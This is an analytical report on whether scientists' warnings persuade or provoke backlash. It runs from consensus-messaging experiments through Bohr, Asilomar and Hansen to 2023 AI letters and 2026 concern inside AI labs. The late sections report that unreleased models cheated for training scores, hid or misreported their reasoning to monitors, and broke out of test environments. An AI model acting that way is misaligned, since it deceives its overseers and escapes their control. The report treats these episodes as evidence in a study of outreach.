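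### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners often tell the public that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. According to the *gateway belief model*, people who learn that experts agree become more likely to accept the experts' view, and then to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applied the model to AI in two experiments, in which messages about consensus increased support.

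The messages promoted AI that benefits society, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a consensus about danger. An honest consensus message about extinction is also hard to write, because researchers disagree. A speaker could truthfully say that most researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey wanted safety research to have more priority, but this is a much weaker claim. A speaker who exaggerated the consensus to AI researchers would be misrepresenting the researchers' own opinions to them.

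### When scientists call for action

Many scientists fear that they will lose credibility if they recommend policies as well as reporting results. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with climate science. According to Nexus Media News, more than 1,200 people each read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional scientist and rated his credibility. The posts ranged from plain information to calls for specific policies.

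Wilson could call for action on climate change, and even for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, without losing credibility. He did lose credibility when he called for building nuclear power plants, according to *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists. His credibility seems to have depended more on what he recommended than on whether he made a recommendation at all.

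Kotcher's result is reassuring but not precise. Six posts and about 1,200 people mean roughly 200 readers per post. By the same calculation as for Field's experiment, the smallest difference between two posts that Kotcher could reliably detect was about

2.8 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.28 standard deviations.

The study could easily have missed a smaller loss of credibility. Climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

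### When a journal endorses a candidate

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. In summer 2021 Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and gave the other half a text about *Nature*'s new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). The analysis covers the 1,536 who supported Trump and the 2,349 who supported Biden.

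The table shows the effect of reading about the endorsement, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks effects too large to attribute to chance.

| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
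| Biden would have handled the pandemic better in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

This is a clear case of messenger derogation without belief backfire. Trump's supporters thought much less of *Nature* and slightly less of scientists in general, but they did not become more convinced that he had handled the pandemic well. Biden's supporters thought only slightly better of the journal, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

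The loss of trust also made Trump supporters less likely to choose *Nature* as a source. Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, and let them choose the source. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the visual design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. At the time, the Delta variant was spreading and Americans were searching for information about it in record numbers.

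Trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who had been sure there would be one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people were learning about *Nature*, not just reacting to a mention of politics. A reader who can't check a journal's articles might reasonably trust it less after finding out that it takes sides. By the same logic, a scientist with a reputation for neutrality stands to lose more trust by taking a political position than one whose politics everyone already knows.

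Zhang did not follow participants over time, so the damage may have faded. The experiment also tested an explicit endorsement from an unusually famous journal. Criticism of Trump without an endorsement might have done less harm.

Zhang reconciles these results with Kotcher's by noting that supporting a policy is a milder form of advocacy than telling people how to vote. The results may also differ because averages can hide a split audience. If Zhang had pooled Trump and Biden supporters, the average fall in trust in US scientists would have been only 0.02 to 0.05 standard deviations, because there were more Biden supporters and their trust rose slightly. An experiment of Kotcher's size would have missed an effect that small, and probably the fall among Trump supporters too.

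### What may carry over to researchers

Belief backfire looks uncommon in both groups. Extinction headlines made the public slightly more worried, and Field's readers showed no sign of backlash. But with 22 readers per passage, Field's experiment had only about an 11% chance of detecting an effect like the 0.25-point change Hoes and Gilardi found. That estimate assumes opinions vary as much as they did on Field's question about overstated risks, which makes the change about 0.21 standard deviations.

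The advice to use real incidents probably applies to researchers, because they have also asked for demonstrations and empirical evidence. But an incident that horrified a focus group may have less effect on a researcher who read about it the day it came out. She may also ask how the company set up the test, and conclude that it shows poor security rather than a model with dangerous goals. A speaker would need to know the technical details well enough to answer her.

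Findings about messengers are harder to apply to AI researchers. Americans in these experiments were judging a stranger or an institution, often through their party loyalties, whereas AI researchers come from many countries and can often judge a speaker by the quality of her work. *Advocacy* distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from her credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to assess whether her research is objective. Kotcher measured credibility with the public, but a safety researcher who speaks out at a company depends mainly on her credibility with other scientists.

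Zhang's method could still help settle Nanda and Soares's disagreement about whether company staff should publicly call for a ban on AGI. An experimenter could send AI researchers the same technical summary, tell a random half that its author had called for a worldwide ban, and offer everyone the full paper. If those told about the author's position asked for the paper less often, Nanda's fear of losing influence would be justified. To detect a fall as large as the one Zhang found among Trump supporters, from 37% to 23%, the experiment would need about 320 researchers who opposed a ban. At Field's rate of completed surveys, that would take at least 4,000 invitations, and more if many respondents supported a ban.

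## Scientists' warnings at critical moments

People who worry about AI often turn to past scientists' warnings for evidence of how colleagues and leaders behave when a great deal is at stake. Experimenters can vary the wording of a warning, but they can't ask participants to decide whether to drop an atomic bomb or shut down their own research. The historical cases have no comparison group, so it's impossible to observe what would have happened without the warning.

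### Bohr and Churchill, 1944

On 16 May 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in London. Bohr, a Nobel laureate who was advising the Allied atomic bomb project, expected a nuclear arms race after the war. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project, without technical details, before they used the bomb. He hoped this would make it easier to agree on international control.

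The meeting lasted about half an hour, and Churchill spent much of it arguing with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bohr, a quiet and long-winded speaker, never properly explained his proposal. When Bohr asked if he could write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter, but not about politics.

President Roosevelt received Bohr much more warmly that August. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the project secret and to investigate Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians. Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least made to see how close he was to a grave crime. Cherwell and other officials defended Bohr, who remained free.

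Churchill's suspicion of Bohr was a severe case of messenger derogation. But Bohr probably did not harden Churchill's opinion, because Churchill already opposed telling the Soviets about the project. A better speaker might have avoided the suspicion but would still have been asking Churchill to give up what Churchill saw as a great advantage. Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so less of it was secret than Churchill thought.

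### The Franck Report, 1945

A year later, on 11 June 1945, seven scientists at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would destroy other countries' trust in America and start an arms race. Their committee, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note pointing out that the report had neglected the lives the bomb might save by ending the war. Days later, Compton, Robert Oppenheimer and two other senior physicists advised the government that they could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

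The committee's colleagues were more sympathetic than the government. In July the laboratory's director polled 150 of its scientists, and only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46% chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a chance to surrender, and 26% chose a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives watching. The 46% figure is hard to interpret because a military demonstration could have meant bombing a city. Nobody polled the scientists before the report, so the results don't show whether it changed their minds.

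The scientists who wrote the report did not become outcasts. One of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, and in 1946 scientists helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control.

### Genetic engineering, 1971 to 1976

The best-known successful warning came in 1971. Robert Pollack, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a tumour-causing monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and he called Berg to object. Berg was defensive at first, but he asked other scientists what they thought and then postponed the experiment, so his first reaction was a poor guide to the call's effect.

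In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the hazards. The letter described the experiments precisely. One kind would have made bacteria resistant to antibiotics that they did not already resist. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of it could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Some influential scientists objected, including Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who feared that guidelines would become law, and James Watson, who wanted to lift the moratorium even though he had signed the letter calling for it.

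The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research in 1976. That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted some of the research at its universities, and members of Congress soon drafted bills to restrict it. Lederberg's fear looked reasonable for a while, but Congress passed none of the bills, and the Institutes relaxed the rules as the expected hazards did not appear. Watson said he regretted signing.

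Biologists therefore accepted the warning when it came, but some later turned against it, partly because years of experiments had passed without the kind of accident they had feared.

### Hansen's testimony, 1988

On 23 June 1988, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world's recent warming was not natural variation. He told reporters it was time to stop waffling and say that the greenhouse effect had arrived. He asked little of the senators beyond accepting this conclusion.

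A year later, the journalist Richard Kerr described other climate scientists' reactions in *Science*, under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". They liked the attention their subject was getting but disliked how Hansen had attracted it. They complained mainly that he had left out the usual caveats. One participant at a scientific meeting guessed that in a secret ballot most people there would say greenhouse warming was probably under way.

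If that guess was right, many of Hansen's critics half agreed with him, and thinking less of him didn't make them doubt his conclusion more. In 1990 the UN's climate panel still expected to wait a decade or more for clear proof that greenhouse gases were warming the planet. By 1995 it had concluded that the evidence suggested a human influence on the climate. Better data explains the change at least as well as Hansen's testimony does, but resentment of Hansen evidently didn't stop his colleagues from accepting the data. He continued to run his NASA institute until 2013.

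### Mirror life, 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or right-handed form, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants.

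Nobody knew how to build a mirror organism, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They wanted work on mirror molecules to continue, because these can't reproduce and might be useful as long-lasting drugs. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasoning.

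Several of the authors had hoped to build mirror cells. One, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had given up her project after learning of the danger. Much of the response was supportive, and scientists held meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss how to prevent the work. Some researchers objected that the danger was remote and that restrictions might spread to harmless chemistry. The main test of the warning will come when somebody is close to making a mirror cell and would have to stop.

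### The arguments about *Superintelligence*, 2014 to 2016

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that AI far more capable than people might be impossible to control, and that researchers should start working on the problem long before anyone could build such a system. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with people who shared Bostrom's worries at a private meeting in Puerto Rico. An open letter published that month called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask researchers to stop any of their work. Thousands of AI researchers eventually signed it.

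Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of the year, but that by December most acknowledged it was better to think about it sooner than later. Conn was writing for the Institute and based this largely on a symposium at a machine-learning conference, so it is weak evidence about the whole profession. It does show how prominent sceptics spoke in front of their peers. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to another star system. He was glad that other people were studying AI ethics but didn't want to spend his own time on it. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought it only responsible to prepare early for such a large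 change.

Some of the hostility came from outside the field. Robert Atkinson, president of a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, accused those who warned about AI of "Luddite-induced paranoia" and feared that their warnings would put AI funding at risk. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied that AI had attracted more investment than ever since the debate intensified. Atkinson's charge gave researchers a practical reason to dislike the warnings, though it is little evidence of what they thought.

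In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who had called the idea a fringe argument, tried to settle the matter by asking fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the respondents, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away, and a quarter said it would never arrive. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

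In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still very worried. They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or worse.

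Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In his reply to Dafoe and Russell, he apologised for this and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he still disagreed about much of the argument. The exchange improved his opinion of Bostrom, or at least how he spoke about him, more than it changed his view of the risk.

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, made a different criticism in the *New York Times*, writing that talk of an existential threat distracted from sexism and racism in existing AI systems. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes her article as typical of a "backlash" that the new attention to long-term AI had provoked.

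Baum also traces researchers' dislike of the subject to the AI winter, when early predictions of human-level AI had failed and most researchers turned to narrower problems. He cites Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer and historian, who wrote in 2010 that researchers avoided advanced AI for fear of losing respectability. A book published in 2014 can't have caused that fear, though it may have hardened some sceptics and certainly gave them a reason to speak up. Among researchers as a whole, support for more safety research rose from about half in 2016 to more than two-thirds in 2022, according to AI Impacts.

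### Did the warnings help create OpenAI?

More troublingly, some listeners may have believed the warning and decided to build the technology themselves. Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December with $1 billion in pledges.

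In February 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had gotten many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a fierce critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know.

People who promoted AI safety welcomed the new organisation. Conn listed its launch among the year's gains for safety research, and Russell and Tegmark counted its money as an investment in beneficial AI. The philosopher Émile Torres is more critical, saying in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that enthusiasts promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, and the same people then panicked at how fast companies were moving. Torres blames the promise of AGI more than the warning about it, but the same people often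 made both. Explaining why a superhuman AI would be dangerous also requires explaining how powerful it would be.

In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort, but Germany never came close to a bomb. Szilard worked on the American one, then joined James Franck's committee in 1945 to try to stop the United States from using it on a city without warning.

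Fear of a worse competitor has since led people to found more AI companies. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a firm that would put safety first, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they believe leading on safety requires building advanced models. In March 2023, Musk both signed the pause letter and incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

The warnings may well have made little difference to how soon powerful AI arrived. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests by wide margins in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out. Large companies expected to make money from AI whether or not anyone feared it. Without OpenAI, many of its early researchers would probably have done similar work at Google or Facebook.

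Worried founders might also run a company better than unworried ones. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, which helped make later models easier to direct. But it also made chatbots much more useful, which strengthened the commercial race. Whether OpenAI's founding did net harm depends on how much sooner it brought dangerous systems and how much its safety work reduced their danger, but nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI.

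Founders who build AGI because they fear a careless rival are still acting on their concern about the risk, so their decision is not backlash, even if it increases the danger.

### The two letters of 2023

The pause letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Popular Science covered it. Its first citation was a paper co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, who rejected the letter's premise. She agreed that companies were in a reckless race, but said nobody had built a "digital mind" or was about to. No leading company announced a six-month halt in response, though Altman said in April that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

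In May the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It set no deadline and did not say who should act. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

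The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* contained no argument, so it could hardly persuade anyone on the merits. Its stated aim was to make people aware of how many experts took severe risks seriously. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, described it as a "coming out" for people who had expressed their concerns only in private. Researchers who had kept quiet because nobody else at work seemed worried could now look up which experts shared their concern.

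Reactions from other AI experts were mixed. LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, had recently tweeted that researchers' most common response to prophecies of doom was "face palming", according to Mobile World Live's *Tech leaders warn of AI extinction threat*, and no leader of Meta signed the statement. Dylan Baker, an engineer at an institute that studies AI's present harms, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The two letters also prompted the Mila researchers to argue publicly against them. Yet the typical AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% both before and after the letters.

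In November 2023 Britain set up an institute to test new AI models and hosted a summit where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The letters were only part of the reason governments acted, since politicians had also spent the year watching ChatGPT spread.

The two letters come closer to a controlled comparison than any other pair of cases. They appeared two months apart, and some scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both. The heads of the three leading companies signed the later letter, which contained no specific request of them, but not the earlier one, which called for them to stop work. The comparison is not perfect, because the earlier letter may also have made the later one easier to sign.

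### November 2026

By late 2026, many of the people raising the alarm worked at the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that were hard, and sometimes impossible, to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to keep future models inside the companies or stop training new ones.

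OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. But several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

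Outsiders were blunter. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety helped launch *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. At least 80 people had signed at launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Nate Soares and David Krueger were among them.

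Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories included safety researchers, critics of AI's present harms, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, considered the wording vague enough for almost anyone to sign. The accompanying charges were more specific. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York.

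Anthropic did not immediately comment to The National, but it had answered similar criticism in September, when it told City AM that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reports that the company also said it has called for regulation for several years, and that its prospectus acknowledged that letting AI design its successors without supervision would be unsafe.

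These replies rest on the old argument for building powerful AI first. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a report that Dario Amodei believes powerful AI might destroy humanity and that survival depends on his company building it before less responsible rivals do. On that view, the company can warn about self-improving AI and build it without contradicting itself. The signatories think this is the same reasoning that launched OpenAI, and that it has had the same result.

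The share sale went ahead and raised $81.3 billion. The statement might do more harm as outreach to Anthropic's researchers, because it tells them that they work for a reckless company with a misleading reputation. Social identity theory suggests that many will defend their employer. Krueger doubted that protests outside the company's offices the next day would influence staff, some of whom had "really drunk the Kool-Aid". But the signatories may have been trying to influence investors or politicians, and thought that worth annoying some engineers.

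The statement could also make the public discount the industry's warnings, since Anthropic is one of their best-known sources. Sceptics have long said that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says that such talk distracts from harms such as AI's use in war. Safety campaigners now also accuse a company of exploiting its warnings, though they believe the warnings are true.

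### Outreach or the companies' own tests?

The employees mostly attribute their fears to what they have seen models do. Mills's sources described models that cheated for higher training scores, and others that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. A source told Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the summer's hacking incident at OpenAI had started a broader shift in how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests after models broke out of test environments, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*.

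The change may have begun slightly earlier. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the commentator Andrew Curran dates it to June among the people he knew at the laboratories and attributes it to what they were seeing in internal tests. OpenAI likewise told Curi that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology, but a company has a motive to deny that staff pressure drives its policy. Curi also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised.

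Earlier outreach may still have mattered, because it gave staff a way to interpret the tests. An engineer who had never heard of alignment might see a model's escape as an ordinary security failure and fix the hole, while one who knew the arguments might see a system pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Paul Christiano, quoted in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk, but he had already been working on alignment for about a decade.

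Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Senior staff probably see more of the alarming results. Many also joined when these companies were small and attracted people who already worried about AI, so their concern may predate those results.

A company could separate the effect of the arguments from that of a frightening test result by sharing the result with randomly chosen teams and surveying staff just before and again afterwards. Suppose 20% of staff who knew neither the arguments nor the result were very worried, compared with 25% of those who knew only the arguments, 30% of those who knew only the result, and 60% of those who knew both. The arguments alone would add 5 percentage points and the result alone 10, but both together would add 40, so most of the effect would come from the combination.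 Outreach that seemed to achieve almost nothing for years could then make a large difference once the evidence arrived. But staff who already knew the arguments might differ in other ways, such as being more anxious, so the survey would have to measure those differences too.

Nobody has published such a survey. Mills's two dozen sources show that the fear exists inside the companies, but they are too few to show how common it is, since Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees.

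### Standing, concreteness and cost

| Case | Speakers' standing | What they asked | Cost to the audience | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Very high in science, low in politics | Tell the Soviet Union about the bomb | High | Refusal and suspicion |
| Franck Report, 1945 | High in science, low in government | Demonstrate the bomb before using it on Japan | High | Refusal |
| Gene-splicing letter, 1974 | Leaders of the same field | Put off certain experiments | Fairly low: a delay | Compliance |
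| Hansen, 1988 | High, but colleagues found him overconfident | Accept that warming had begun | Low | Attention, and criticism from colleagues |
| Puerto Rico letter, 2015 | A mix of AI professors and outsiders | Do more safety research | Low | Thousands of signatures |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Mixed | Halt the largest training runs for six months | High | No halt |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Leading scientists and executives | Treat the risk as a global priority | Low | Many signatures and some government action |
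| Mirror life, 2024 | Leaders of the same field | Never build a mirror organism | Low, for now | Broad support |
| AI company staff, 2026 | High: their employers need them | Hold back or stop training new models | High | Some delays and new requirements |
| MisAnthropic statement, 2026 | High, but mostly outsiders to the company | Reject Anthropic's pursuit of power | Unclear | The share sale went ahead |

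Audiences seem to have responded more to how much a request demanded of them than to the standing of whoever made it. Few scientists have had a higher reputation than Bohr, yet he came away under suspicion. Among requests from people outside the decision, audiences refused the three most demanding (Bohr's, Franck's and the pause letter's) and largely accepted the four undemanding ones that asked people to do or endorse something. If the size of the demand made no difference, the three refusals would fall on exactly the three most demanding requests only once in 35 times. That figure is weak evidence, though, because anyone who rates the demands today already knows how each case ended.

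Concrete requests made compliance easier to check. A biologist in 1974 could tell whether an experiment was on the list, and so could biologists in other laboratories, but nobody can tell whether a company has treated the risk of extinction as a global priority. Concreteness did not guarantee success, however, since the Franck Report and the pause letter both failed despite being quite specific.

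In the two biological cases, Berg had also postponed his own experiment and Adamala had abandoned hers, so colleagues could hardly accuse them of seeking an advantage. Musk, by contrast, signed a letter asking his competitors to pause while he was setting up a company to catch up with them.

A refusal is not necessarily backlash. Churchill, Stimson and the AI companies all turned down demanding requests, but there is little sign that the warnings made them less convinced of the danger. The clearest damage was to the speakers' reputations, as with *Nature* after it endorsed Biden.

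### The warnings people remember

These cases are a poor sample of scientists' warnings. Historians retell Bohr's meeting because the arms race he predicted took place. If it had not, the meeting might be little known. Pollack's call to Berg is famous only because gene splicing became important. Many other researchers must have talked a colleague out of an experiment, or annoyed one, without anyone recording it.

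The cases people cite also depend on their views. People who worry about AI like to cite the atomic scientists, as Hendrycks did in 2023. A sceptic might start with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines on that scale did not happen, and critics still cite the book as a reason to distrust warnings of catastrophe.

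The cases are also not independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute deliberately chose Asilomar for its 2017 meeting on AI, and the scientists who warned about mirror life knew how biologists had handled their warning in 1974. A later warning may succeed because the scientists giving it learned from the earlier one, or because audiences have come to expect scientists to give such warnings.

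A fairer test would start from a list of warnings chosen without regard to what happened next, such as every warning that scientists published in one journal over 20 years. This list would include forgotten warnings. For each warning, researchers could record what the scientists asked for, how their colleagues responded, and whether the danger was real.
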